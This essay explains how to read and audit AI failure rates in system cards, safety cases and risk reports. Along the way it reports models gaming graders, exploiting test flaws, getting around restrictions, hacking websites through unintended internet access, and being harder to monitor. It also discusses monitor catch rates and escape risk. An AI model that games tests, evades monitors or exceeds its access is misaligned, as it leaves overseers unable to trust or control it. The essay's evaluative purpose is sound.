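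Anyone who quotes "half as many" should also give the two counts. Between two equally well-behaved models, a gap as large as 30 versus 60, for example, would arise by chance only about once in 500 comparisons, while a gap as large as 3 versus 6 would arise about half the time. Readers can also use the counts to work out how rare the behaviour is. Sixty flags in 54,000 tasks would be 0.11%, and thirty would be 0.06%, assuming at most one flag per task.

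The number of flags also depends on how much misbehaviour the monitor notices, as well as how often the model misbehaves. OpenAI's system card for Astra reports that the model is less monitorable than Sol, which broadly means that its misbehaviour is harder to detect from what a monitor can see. If a monitor caught 80% of Sol's misbehaviour and only 40% of Astra's, Astra would receive half as many flags for the same amount of misbehaviour. A drop that steep would be surprising, but a smaller one could still account for part of the improvement. To rule this out, evaluators could plant known misbehaviour from both models among the tasks and measure how much of each model's the monitor catches.

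The simulation covers one pathway, coding by OpenAI's own staff. Customers' agents also browse, buy things and send email, often for people who can't check the work as well as a software engineer can. OpenAI has partly addressed this gap by monitoring all tool-using activity in Astra's external deployment, which it says takes significant computing power. Monitoring all of this activity avoids the sampling problem in Anthropic's internal figure, and OpenAI could in principle publish a rate for each type of work customers do.

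### Splits that keep a trend honest

The Fable 5.1 card reports how often, during training, the model reasoned about being graded. Evaluators worry about this because a model that reasons about its grader may behave differently when it isn't being graded. The rate was higher in long episodes than in short ones, and episode length changed over training, so a pooled rate could have drifted without any change in the model. Anthropic therefore split the episodes into four groups, by length and by whether they involved agentic coding, and found that the rate in each group stayed fairly constant.

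Anthropic also tested its choice of denominator. Some prompts tell the model that a grader exists, and episodes with those prompts never count as failures because mentioning the grader is then unremarkable. Anthropic calculated the rates with and without these episodes in the denominator, and neither the order of the four groups nor the flat trend changed. It also compared Mythos 5.1 with Opus 5 on the same tasks and gave 95% confidence intervals. The comparison is sound, but the rates are too high to represent training as a whole because Anthropic chose tasks where grader awareness was common.

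### Figures that change from one card to the next

A reader comparing cards to find a trend will see the same model's score change from one card to the next. Many of the tables for Fable 5.1 carry a note that results for earlier models differ from previous cards because of routine updates to the evaluations. Gray Swan also found that some of its earlier runs for the Claude 5 models, labelled "without thinking", had used thinking because a default setting had changed. The new card corrects and explains the error, but anyone who copied the old figures still has them under the wrong label.

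Internal monitoring has also changed. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes expanding the company's offline monitoring to most other kinds of internal agent use. This is good for safety, but it makes rates harder to compare because the new mix of work could raise or lower the share of completions with a workaround. Anthropic is suitably cautious, writing only that Fable 5.1 gets around restrictions at a rate "probably below" that of Mythos 5. It adds that an apparent increase in how often the model misstates users' wishes to other agents may come from changes in Anthropic's own safeguards.

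A single card can change too. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) says the company may update its cards, for instance with new evaluations when a model improves. Updating is better than keeping old results, but a board paper that quotes a card should give the date of the version it used.

*Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reviews the newer Fable 5.2 card, which has separate sections for impossible tasks, sandbox escapes, and publishing harmful content in public software registries. Reporting these separately makes it harder for an average to obscure a bad result.

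Some of the new card's denominators are very small. In two exercises on biological and chemical risk, 13 of 16 participants in one and 14 of 16 in the other thought they couldn't have finished the task within 16 hours without the model. The exposure unit is a person, and the 95% interval for 13 of 16 runs from 54% to 96%. People also often misjudge what they could have done without help. Graders gave no report more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility.

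Mowshowitz agrees with Anthropic that the model falls short of the higher biology threshold, but wants to know what result would have crossed it. A larger trial would narrow the interval but would not establish what that result is. Model A's committee, by contrast, knew its limit was 1% before it saw any results.

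## How safety cases and risk reports use failure rates

Model A's 1% limit could be the top claim of a safety case: "Model A fails on no more than 1% of tasks in any pathway." The claim is what the developer wants the committee to accept, the evidence is what the developer has found, and the argument is the reasoning that links the two. Developers usually split the top claim into smaller ones until each is narrow enough for a test or an expert to settle.

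*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, describes two kinds of safety case. In an inability case, the developer argues that the model can't do dangerous tasks, so a high failure rate on those tasks supports the case. In a control case, the developer argues that safeguards would stop the model from doing dangerous tasks it is capable of, so the relevant rate is how often the safeguards fail.

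The top claim about Model A splits into one claim per pathway. As the confidence intervals showed, the tests support the claim for files, leave it undecided for web browsing and refute it for desktop control. The pooled rate of 0.48% can't support the top claim, because that claim covers every pathway. The developer could switch off desktop control, but would then need evidence that it stays off, as well as more web tests.

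*Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case* (Bowman, 2025) describes Anthropic's pilot report on Claude Opus 4. The report took six months, involved hundreds of people and identified nine representative pathways to catastrophe. General arguments that a model is too weak, well enough aligned or well enough controlled turned out to be inadequate for today's models.

### Adding routes and multiplying safeguards

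Most safety cases are about risk over a period, so the failure rate has to be multiplied by the amount of use in that period. Model A destroyed a user's work in 4 of 10,000 tasks. At that rate, a million tasks a year would lead to about 400 cases of lost work. If a disaster happens once in 100 million tasks, a service that handles a billion tasks a year would have about ten a year on average.

Suppose a developer has identified three independent routes to some catastrophe, each with a 1% chance per year. The chance that none of them happens is 0.99³, or 97.03%, so the total risk is about 3%. If the three instead always happened together, the total would be 1%, and if no two could happen in the same year, it would be exactly 3%. Whatever the dependence, the total is at least the largest individual risk and at most the sum of all three. Adding the individual risks therefore can't understate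 the total, if the list of routes is complete and the individual figures are right.

The total chance is therefore at least as high as the chance for the weakest route. If the three chances were 1%, 1% and 20%, eliminating the first two would still leave 20%. Adding another route can only raise the total or leave it unchanged, whereas adding safe file tasks lowered Model A's pooled rate. To keep eight routes under 1% in total, a developer could allow each one 0.125%, much as aviation regulators divided their overall limit among about 100 failure conditions.

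Safeguards combine differently, because harm gets through only if all of them fail. As with the paired AI monitors in the aviation section, the result depends on how much their failures overlap. Two safeguards that each miss 10% of attacks together let through 1% if their failures are independent, and up to 10% if they miss the same attacks. If each missed 100 of 1,000 attacks, and 60 of those attacks got past both, the combined rate would be 6%. Multiplying the two rates can understate the risk tenfold in this example, whereas adding the risks from separate routes never understates the total.

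Independence can also be a bad assumption even if it holds most of the time. Suppose two safeguards together let through 1% of attacks, but there is a 5% chance that both rest on a mistaken belief about the model and neither works at all. The expected share of attacks that get through is then 0.95 × 1% + 0.05 × 100%, or about 6%. Adding a third safeguard that misses 10% but rests on the same belief lowers this only to 5.1%, so the money would be better spent on testing the belief further.

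### Three published examples

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) sets out a full safety case for a hypothetical developer whose AI assistant could help novices cause large-scale harm. The other two examples, Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report and OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), come from real companies.

| Example | Pathways named | What carries a number | Denominator | How the parts become a verdict |
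|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clymer and colleagues | One | Every input to the estimate | Serious attempts, counted per year | Multiply out the yearly harm and compare it with a threshold |
| Anthropic | Eight for misalignment | Some of the supporting tests | None for the overall rating | Rate three types of misalignment in words, then judge the whole |
| OpenAI | Three stages of a model's life | The time needed to stop a model | None, since the figure is a delay | Review the model before it moves to the next stage |

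### From a red team's time to yearly harm

The top claim in the misuse safety case is that the assistant doesn't raise the risk of a certain class of harm above a threshold. Three claims support it. The first is that the assistant can raise that risk only by helping novices along one pathway. The second is that the risk through that pathway stays below the threshold while the safeguards are in place and the developer follows its own procedures. The third is that the safeguards will stay in place.

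The developer uses tests to support the second claim. A red team tries to get the assistant to answer a set of harmful requests, and the developer records how much time each member spends per fulfilled request. The developer then adds the time it takes to get a new account after a ban, which is measured in a separate test. Clymer and colleagues measure time because a persistent attacker will usually get through eventually, so they need to know whether a novice would give up first.

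A formula then converts the time into harm:

added harm per year = attempts per year × damage per success × (chance of success with the safeguarded assistant − chance with no assistant)

In a hypothetical case, novices make 20 attempts a year. A novice has a 10% chance of success if they finish the work and none if they give up. The red team's results imply that getting past the safeguards adds 150 days to the work.

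| | Days of work needed | Novices who would persist that long | Chance of success per attempt | Successes per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No assistant | 300 | 4% | 0.4% | 0.08 |
| Assistant without safeguards | 50 | 50% | 5% | 1.0 |
| Assistant with safeguards | 200 | 10% | 1% | 0.2 |

The safeguarded assistant adds 0.12 successes a year, or about one every eight years. (The paper's printed formula for the risk with no assistant contains the success curve for the unsafeguarded assistant, evidently by mistake. Anyone who followed it literally would get −0.8 here and conclude that the assistant prevents harm.)

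Only the 150-day figure comes from the safeguard test. Threat experts estimate the number of attempts, the damage and how long novices would persist, and there are few past cases to check those estimates against. Expert assessment is also the stated evidence that Y is the only pathway that matters, that the test requests are representative and that the model's assumptions are conservative. If experts had estimated 200 attempts instead of 20, the estimated added harm would be ten times as high with the same test results.

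The estimate also depends on what counts as an attempt. Clymer and colleagues count only those on which a novice spends more than two weeks, and assume that nobody succeeds faster. That assumption may hold for today's assistants, but if a better one let a novice finish in ten days, the calculation would leave out the most dangerous cases. The model also holds the number of attempts fixed, though more people might try if an assistant made success easier. If the assistant's availability raised the number of attempts from 20 to 30, the added risk in the invented case would rise from 0.12 to 0.22.

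Safeguards can also fail all at once if somebody publishes a jailbreak that works on every request. Clymer and colleagues simulated this kind of failure. In their example, yearly risk took three months to cross the threshold because novices need time to use the new access. A developer that fixed the problem within one month would therefore stay below the threshold. Clymer and colleagues call the one-month figure arbitrary and leave faster threats as an open problem. The argument would fail for any harm that a novice could cause within days of the jailbreak.

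### Anthropic's move from "very low" to "low"

Anthropic's August report names eight pathways for misalignment. A model could deliberately do poor safety research, sabotage particular safety projects, plant backdoors in code, poison the training data of later models, copy itself out of the company, run without authorisation inside it, undermine other AI developers, or undermine major governments.

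Anthropic divides the risk through these pathways among three types of misalignment, rather than adding up eight yearly risks. It breaks each type down into the chance that it occurs, the harm if it does, and the share of that harm that nobody prevents. Mowshowitz goes through the claims one by one in a commentary also called *Anthropic Risk Report*.

| Type of misalignment | Does it occur, and how harmful is it? | Would Anthropic prevent the catastrophe? |
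|---|---|---|
| Known | It occurs, but expected harm is low | Likely |
| Unknown, across many situations | Very unlikely to occur | Somewhat likely |
| Unknown, in particular situations | Expected harm is low, with less confidence | Likely |

Two further claims cover what the table leaves out. One is that the eight pathways are a sufficient list, and the other is that the risk from deliberately engineered misalignment is low.

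The arithmetic of the decomposition is sound, but the parts aren't independent. Much of the evidence is that Anthropic looked for severe misalignment and didn't find it, which is reassuring only if models can't hide it. Anthropic's first claim is that they probably can't hide it well, and the company concedes that many of its other claims would fail if this one did. Like the shared belief in the safeguard example above, this claim affects several parts at once, and doubt about it could easily outweigh everything in the table.

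Failure rates are used in the argument about prevention. Anthropic reasons that a model would have to misbehave many times to cause a catastrophe, and that monitors would catch it at least once. A monitor that flags 10% of bad actions would catch at least one of 50 independent bad actions 99.5% of the time. Anthropic's monitoring has a second stage that cuts false alarms by a factor of about 185, but according to Mowshowitz it also discards most of the true alarms in two cases. If it discarded half of the true alarms, the chance of catching at least one of the 50 actions would still be 92%. The chance of catching the model would fall to 5% if it could do the harm in a single action, and to zero if all its actions were unmonitored.

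Incidents over the summer tested this reasoning. In one set of evaluations, models had unintended internet access 141,006 times, and in three incidents they hacked real websites. That is a rate of about 1 in 47,000, which could have been used to argue for leaving the rating unchanged. Mowshowitz instead emphasizes that Anthropic noticed only when events at OpenAI prompted a retrospective review. The incidents are therefore evidence against the claim that Anthropic would notice, however low their rate.

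In the system card for Fable 5.1, Anthropic says it changed the rating from "very low" to "low" because it was more uncertain after disclosures about how models had behaved in cybersecurity evaluations. The August report says its arguments "likely still support" the old rating, as quoted in The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Even with the new rating, Anthropic was not slowing development broadly, though it would keep a stronger internal model, Model 2, unreleased, according to Axios's *Anthropic sees AI risks rising* (2026).

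Mowshowitz spotted a problem with the old rating that is unrelated to the incidents. If the risk from engineered misalignment alone is "low", the total risk can't be "very low", because a total is never smaller than one of its parts. Anthropic may have used "low" loosely for engineered misalignment, but numbers would have made the inconsistency obvious.

Anthropic raised February's rating for known chemical and biological weapons from "very low" to "low" because it discovered that its biology classifiers had been off for contractors' traffic for eleven months. The Next Web also describes an access path that stayed open for several weeks and, for about two of them, gave access to Mythos Preview without the blocking classifiers. Anthropic closed the path the day it found out. In its February case, Anthropic evidently assumed that the classifiers were running on every route.

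Anthropic's assessment of automated research uses a test called CoBench, which measures how often a model can find the root cause of problems that Anthropic's staff have already solved. Model 2 scored 62.8%, against 54.8% for Mythos Preview, and Anthropic thinks that about 85% would indicate a model able to replace its research staff. But Anthropic had removed the problems that Mythos Preview solves reliably. If those were half of the original set and Model 2 could solve them too, it would have scored about 81% on the full set. Removing easy problems makes the test better at telling strong models apart, but the score is no longer the share of research problems a model can solve.

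### OpenAI's three stages

OpenAI organises its November account by stage. During research it keeps models in sandboxes, during internal deployment it tests their alignment and watches their behaviour closely, and during external deployment it protects against misuse and misalignment at scale. A model needs a review before it moves from one stage to the next.

A stage such as external deployment covers more than one pathway, since it includes both misuse and misalignment. A safety case for that stage would therefore need the worst pathway's failure rate for attacks and a rate weighted by real use for accidents.

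The most specific number is a time limit for stopping a model during research. According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026), a Japanese news report, OpenAI runs training without an internet connection, monitoring stops a job automatically if the model reaches the internet anyway, and a separate mechanism stops a model's output within 35 seconds of an order. The limit is a useful commitment, but the delay before somebody gives the order may matter far more. If it took an hour to notice the problem, the stop mechanism would account for only about 1% of the time before the model stopped. A committee should also ask how often the mechanism works. Supporting a claim that it works at least 95% of the time would take 59 drills without a failure.

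In September, OpenAI wrote that no frontier reinforcement learning run should continue without structured safety documentation. That makes the training run the unit of exposure, and a small risk per run adds up over many runs. With a 0.1% chance of a serious escape in each run and 500 independent runs a year, the chance of at least one escape that year is 39%. A reviewer who approved each run separately might never see this combined risk.

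The verdict on whether to deploy a model is a judgement. OpenAI's 2025 framework, which the company is rewriting, allows a highly capable model to be deployed only once the associated risks are "sufficiently minimized". Unlike Model A's 1%, that standard doesn't specify which test result would be too high.

### Numbers or words

Critics of numerical estimates can point out that there is no track record of AI catastrophes to calibrate them against. The figure of 0.12 successes a year in the misuse example is mostly opinion, but a board may mistake it for a measurement because it has a decimal point. On automated research, Anthropic wrote in August that the probabilities are difficult to assess and that its staff had no consensus on a specific likelihood, a disagreement that a single figure such as 2% would have hidden.

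Clymer and colleagues accept much of this. They call their own calculation a toy model with highly uncertain parameters, but think an uncertain model is generally more helpful than none. Erring on the side of caution doesn't solve the problem, because the overestimates multiply. If a developer overestimates each of five multiplied inputs by a factor of two, the result is 32 times too high. Clymer and colleagues warn that such overcautious evaluations risk "crying wolf".

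But a verbal rating such as "low" also requires estimating how likely the harm is, how bad it would be and how well the safeguards work, and then combining those estimates. In the second row of Anthropic's table, one reader might take "very unlikely" to mean 1% and another 10%. If both think "somewhat likely" to prevent the catastrophe means 60%, they end up with risks of 0.4% and 4%, so they could agree with the same sentence but want opposite decisions.

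Verbal ratings also hide changes in risk. Anthropic (2025) rated the risk from Claude Opus 4 as "very low, but not completely negligible". In April 2026, it rated the risk from Mythos Preview as "very low, but higher than for previous models". The risk had risen by Anthropic's own account, but the rating was still "very low". The later change is hard to compare with these because Anthropic also changed what it was rating, from "sabotage" in February to "misalignment in high-stakes settings" by August.

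Disagreements also become harder to settle. Mowshowitz would be inclined to call the August risk "medium", and adds that "very low", "low" and "medium" have no strict definitions. Mowshowitz may think catastrophe is more likely than Anthropic does, or they may agree on the likelihood and use the words differently.

Reviewers can still assess a risk report's argument without numbers. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that the report didn't adequately support the February claim that the risk from automated research was very low. Adding a percentage to that claim wouldn't have answered the objection, which was to the argument behind it.

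Numbers are most justified for the parts of a safety case that evaluators can measure, such as how many attacks get past two safeguards together or how much traffic a classifier covers. For the rest, a range with reasons is better than a single figure or an adjective. In the invented case, if an expert expects between 5 and 200 serious attempts a year, the added harm ranges from 0.03 to 1.2 successes a year. The uncertainty about attempts wouldn't affect the decision if the threshold were 2 successes a year, but if it were 0.1, the committee would know that the decision depends on this estimate and that more red-teaming wouldn't settle it.

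Clymer and colleagues begin by converting a developer's verbal risk levels into numerical thresholds, much as the FAA's guidance does for aircraft failures. Even a rough conversion, such as defining "low" as between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 per year, would have shown whether the April increase was a small change within one risk level or covered most of the distance to the next.

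## Writing the report and checking someone else's

The committee's decision on Models A and B fits on one page. The table below assumes that customers will give the agent 100,000 tasks a month, of which 40% involve files and code, 30% web browsing and 30% desktop control. The ranges in brackets are 95% intervals, calculated as if every test were independent.

| | Model A | Model B | What it supports under the 1% limit |
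|---|---|---|---|
| Files and code | 8 of 8,000, 0.1% (0.04% to 0.20%) | 1 of 2,000, 0.05% (0.001% to 0.28%) | Release either |
| Web browsing | 15 of 1,500, 1% (0.6% to 1.6%) | 24 of 3,000, 0.8% (0.5% to 1.2%) | Both pass on the observed rate, but run more tests |
| Desktop control (worst pathway) | 25 of 500, 5% (3.3% to 7.3%) | 200 of 5,000, 4% (3.5% to 4.6%) | Hold back from both |
| All three, weighted by expected use | 1.84% (1.2% to 2.4%) | 1.46% (1.3% to 1.7%) | Release neither with everything switched on |
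| Files and browsing only, weighted | 0.49% (0.3% to 0.7%) | 0.37% (0.2% to 0.5%) | Release either without desktop control |
| Expected failures a month | 1,840, or 340 without desktop control | 1,460, or 260 without desktop control | The limit allows 1,000, or 700 without desktop control |
| Not tested | Email, deliberate attacks | Email, deliberate attacks | Keep email off and claim nothing about attacks |

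The page should open with the recommendation, which here is to release either model for files and browsing, leave desktop control and email switched off, and run more browsing tests.

Web browsing is the only category where the decision is close. The committee hasn't specified whether its 1% limit applies to the observed rate or to the top of the interval. Both models pass on the observed rate. If the whole interval has to be below 1%, neither passes, and the committee could release only files and code for now. Model B would need about 9,500 browsing tests in total to bring the whole interval below 1%, assuming it kept failing 0.8% of them. If Model A's true rate is exactly 1%, no number of tests is likely to settle whether it is above or below the limit. The committee should choose which reading to use before it sees any results.

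The evidence on the page for preferring Model B is weak. Its weighted failure rate is 0.38 percentage points lower than Model A's, but the interval for that difference runs from 0.24 points in Model A's favour to 1 point in Model B's, and different teams wrote the two sets of tests. Excluding desktop control, the gap is about 0.1 points. The committee could reasonably choose between the models on price.

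The page omits the pooled rates of 0.48% and 2.25% because they would make Model A look safer than Model B. It also omits Model A's 20% failure rate on Spanish desktop tasks, which can't change the decision while desktop control is off. That rate would belong on the page if the committee were considering turning desktop control on.

The last row is the easiest to leave out. Yu and colleagues reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that only 72 (34%) stated which risks they didn't cover.

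*Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), by researchers at Princeton University, argues for also reporting how severe the failures are and whether the same tasks fail on every run. For Model A, the page could add that four of the 48 failures destroyed a user's work. The Princeton group tested 14 models, running each task five times, and found that accuracy rose steadily between early 2024 and late 2025 while reliability barely improved. That is a good reason to ask how much results vary between runs, though the group describes its findings as preliminary and based on a limited set of benchmarks.

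### How people read rates

People often pay more attention to the number of failures than to the number of opportunities for failure, which psychologists call denominator neglect or ratio bias. In *When a 12.86% mortality is more dangerous than 24.14%*, Yamagishi (1997) asked people to rate the riskiness of 11 well-known causes of death, with death tolls given out of either 100 or 10,000. Participants rated cancer as riskier when told it killed "1,286 out of 10,000 people" than when told it killed "24.14 out of 100 people", although the second risk is nearly twice as high. The other ten causes showed a similar pattern, and a second experiment replicated the finding.

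The choice of time period can affect how risky something seems, just as the choice of denominator can. Bonner and Newell (2008), in *How to make a risk seem riskier*, gave 48 Australian undergraduates death tolls per day and per year, a week apart and in varying order. On average, the students rated all 11 causes of death as riskier in the yearly version, with overall means of 14.53 for yearly and 13.23 for daily tolls on a scale from 0 to 25. The effect was modest, about a third of a standard deviation, and 18 of the 48 students tended to rate the daily version as riskier.

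Bonner and Newell also describe a much larger effect in a 2006 experiment by Pinto-Prades and colleagues, who asked people to choose between medical treatments that carried a risk of death. When the risk was stated out of 100, participants would accept one treatment with up to a 37.1% chance of death. When it was stated out of 1,000, they would accept at most 17.6%.

The bias also appears in bets, but less consistently. According to *Cognitive Reflection, Decision Biases, and Response Times*, most participants in an experiment by Denes-Raj and Epstein preferred an 8-in-100 chance of winning to a 1-in-10 chance. In a Japanese test of students and online workers, described in *Conducting Online Behavioral Research Using Crowdsourcing Services in Japan*, most people chose the better odds, including 73.4% of those who passed a check that they were reading the instructions and 61.5% of those who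 failed it. Careful reading seems to help, but more than a quarter of those who passed still chose the worse odds.

None of these experiments recruited regulators or members of release committees, so the size of the effect on them is unknown. But trained professionals can make related mistakes. Mammography screening is often said to cut deaths from breast cancer by 25%. *Using Visual Aids to Improve Communication of Risks about Health* explains that this means 3 deaths per 1,000 women instead of 4. Yet in a survey of 150 gynaecologists, 31% thought it meant 25 or 250 fewer deaths per 1,000. A safety report can cause the same confusion by saying only that Model B has "20% fewer desktop failures" than Model A. The reader also needs to know that this means 4 failures per 100 tasks instead of 5.

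Percentages and counts can also affect readers' estimates of risk differently. Chiba, Haganuma and colleagues (2026), in *Correcting COVID-19 Risk Misperceptions via Information Provision*, ran an experiment in Japan in April 2023, when most respondents overestimated their risk from Covid-19. Recent infection figures lowered their estimates when given as percentages but not when given as counts. This suggests giving both, as the table does for monthly failures. It doesn't show that percentages are always better, because a committee may start out underestimating the risk.

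For Models A and B, the simplest precaution is to put every rate over the same number. Out of 10,000 tasks of each type, Model A would fail 10 file tasks, 100 browsing tasks and 500 desktop tasks, and Model B would fail 5, 80 and 400. The limit is 100. If Yamagishi's result carries over, both models' figures and the limit will all seem more alarming than they would as percentages. Mixing formats is worse, because "500 in 10,000" for one model and "4%" for the other would exaggerate the gap. Using the same period throughout is a similar precaution. Model A's 1,840 failures a month are also about 61 a day or 22,000 a year, and a reporter could make the reader more or less worried by choosing among these figures.

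The "1 in X" format is a poor choice for comparisons. Weighted by expected use, Model A fails on 1 task in 54 and Model B on 1 in 68. The numerator is always 1, so the reader has to compare the denominators and remember that the larger one means less risk.

*How perceptions of low probability risk are influenced*, by Flynn and Li, summarises research by Stone and colleagues, who found that people judged small risks more accurately when the number harmed and the number at risk were both in text or both in graphics. If a chart draws the failures as red dots but gives the total only in its caption, readers may judge the risk less accurately.

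When a figure depends on a condition, as with alarms from a monitor, natural frequencies help by replacing percentages of percentages with counts from one starting group. Suppose a monitor flags 90% of Model A's failures and 2% of the tasks that go well. Out of 100,000 tasks, 1,840 fail and the monitor flags 1,656 of them. It also flags 1,963 of the 98,160 that go well. Fewer than half of the 3,619 flags are real failures, so the committee should expect its reviewers to spend most of their time on false alarms. Given only the percentages, many readers would assume that a flagged task is probably a failure.

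### Lowering the rate without improving the model

Suppose Model A's team repeats its evaluation with 4,000 file tasks, 3,000 browsing tasks and 3,000 desktop tasks, a mix that matches expected use. At the same failure rates as before, the model fails 184 times in 10,000 tasks, or 1.84%. The team then makes three changes to the report without changing the model.

| Change | Failures | Denominator | Pooled rate |
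|---|---|---|---|
| None | 184 | 10,000 tasks | 1.84% |
| Add 5,000 file tasks | 189 | 15,000 tasks | 1.26% |
| Drop 45 desktop runs as "technical errors" | 144 | 14,955 tasks | 0.96% |
| Count responses, at 40 per task | 144 | 598,200 responses | 0.02% |

The second change is enough to get Model A under the limit, and the third makes the limit look irrelevant.

A reviewer would notice the extra file tasks by comparing the test mix with the expected mix. File tasks now make up 60% of the tests but only 40% of expected use. The reviewer would also notice them from the pathway-specific rates, because adding file tasks doesn't change the 5% rate for desktop control.

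The dropped runs are harder to spot, since dropping them lowers the desktop rate too, from 5% to 3.6%. But the team planned 15,000 tasks and reported only 14,955. The reviewer should ask how many runs the team started in each pathway, how many it excluded, and how the excluded runs ended. All 45 were failures. If the errors had nothing to do with the model's behaviour, only two or three of the excluded runs should have been failures.

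A reviewer can easily convert a per-response failure rate back to a per-task rate if the report gives the number of responses per task. For example, a rate of 0.024% per response, at 40 responses per task, is 0.96% per task. If the report doesn't give the number of responses per task, the reviewer can't check the rate against a limit set for tasks.

Each change can also have an innocent reason. A run that ended because the evaluator's own server went down is no evidence about the model. In its playbook for outside evaluators, OpenAI treats broken tasks as common enough to check for every time, and wants reports to state how many results refusals affected. The safest approach to exclusions is to write the rule before testing, have someone apply it without knowing how each run ended, and report the rate with and without the excluded runs. Here those rates would be 1.26% and 0.96%. Since they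 fall on opposite sides of the limit, someone should read the 45 transcripts on the committee's behalf. If Model A caused the errors, the runs are failures and belong in both counts.

The rules for what counts as a success can change a result even more. OpenAI's playbook cites METR's evaluation of GPT-5.4, which estimated the model's time horizon. This is the length of task, measured by how long a person would take, that the model can complete with a stated reliability. The first estimate was about 13 hours. Human reviewers then found that the model had succeeded on some tasks by exploiting flaws in the tests, and disqualifying those successes cut the estimate to about 6 hours. METR reported the adjustment, so readers could see how much it changed the estimate.

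The best protection is a record of changes to the test. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science asks evaluators who refine a test while running it to document what they changed, why, and how it affected the results. With that record, a reviewer of Model A would see that the rate fell from 1.84% to 0.96% although the model hadn't changed.

### What the rules require

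Developers can mostly choose their own denominators, because neither the EU's code of practice, California's frontier AI law nor NIST's guidance prescribes one.

The EU has the strongest powers. Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose AI models, restrict their market access and fine their providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million (Stan 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The EU AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24 (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). By November the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents (Uuk 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

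The *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) is a voluntary way for providers to show that they comply. Its safety chapter applies only to general-purpose models that pose systemic risk. The closest it comes to a rule about denominators is an appendix requiring evaluations to be reproducible and externally valid, meaning that the results should hold outside the test. A pooled rate from a test mix unlike real use would be hard to defend as externally valid, but the code lets the provider choose the exposure unit and the weights.

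The code's rules on serious incidents, which Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) summarises, are more detailed. Providers have to watch for incidents in outside sources such as the press and incident databases, and give users a way to report them. A report to the authorities covers the timeline, the harm, the people affected, the chain of events, the model's part in it, the root cause and any corrective action. The first report is due within 2 to 15 days, depending on severity, with updates every four weeks and a final report within 60 days after the incident is resolved.

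All of that describes the numerator. The summary doesn't call for the number of conversations or tasks the model handled during the incident. The AI Office can ask for that number in a request for information, without needing a new rule.

Santoro wrote in April that the AI Act's incident reporting would start in August 2026. The EU has since postponed its main rules on high-risk systems, such as hiring software, by sixteen months, according to Brinsa (2026) in *Brussels Just Started Asking for Proof*, so Santoro's date is probably too early for those systems.

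California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish how they assess and manage catastrophic risks. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally within 15 days. A developer could meet both requirements without publishing any failure rates.

US federal health rules have the same gap. Santoro describes them as disclosure regimes, which require organisations to describe their training data and how they manage bias, but not to report a rate of harm. Insurers may demand harm rates before regulators do. Several large insurers, including AIG, have asked for permission to limit their exposure to AI-related claims, and Santoro expects that pressure to favour organisations that can demonstrate measurable safety outcomes.

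NIST's guidance is voluntary, and much of it is still in draft. The January 2026 draft on benchmark tests comes closest to the table for Models A and B. It recommends reporting confidence intervals or standard errors and limiting claims to what the test covered (Smith, 2026, *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices*). It also suggests that evaluators consider publishing results for individual test items alongside the totals. An outside reviewer could use those results to divide the data into new pathways or apply different weights without asking the developer.

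In August, NIST (2026) released another draft for comment, on designing evaluations. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) followed on November 24, with comments open until February 22. It concerns uplift from superintelligence (SI), meaning how much a system helps people do something they would otherwise find harder. The international guide for outside evaluators won't settle the matter either, because it doesn't cover how to interpret results.

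### Questions for a reviewer

1. What counts as one opportunity to fail, and how many of them are there in a typical task?
2. How many runs did the evaluators start, and what happened to any that are missing from the results?
3. How does the test mix differ from expected use, and where did the estimate of expected use come from?
4. Which pathway has the highest failure rate, and can the committee switch it off?
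5. Did the team choose the pathways, the weights and the number of tests before seeing any results?
6. How many different prompts were there, as opposed to repeated runs?
7. Which safeguards were running during the tests, and how would anyone know if they stopped working after release?
8. Would the recommendation change if the true rate were at the top of its interval?
9. What will customers or attackers do with the model that nobody has tested?
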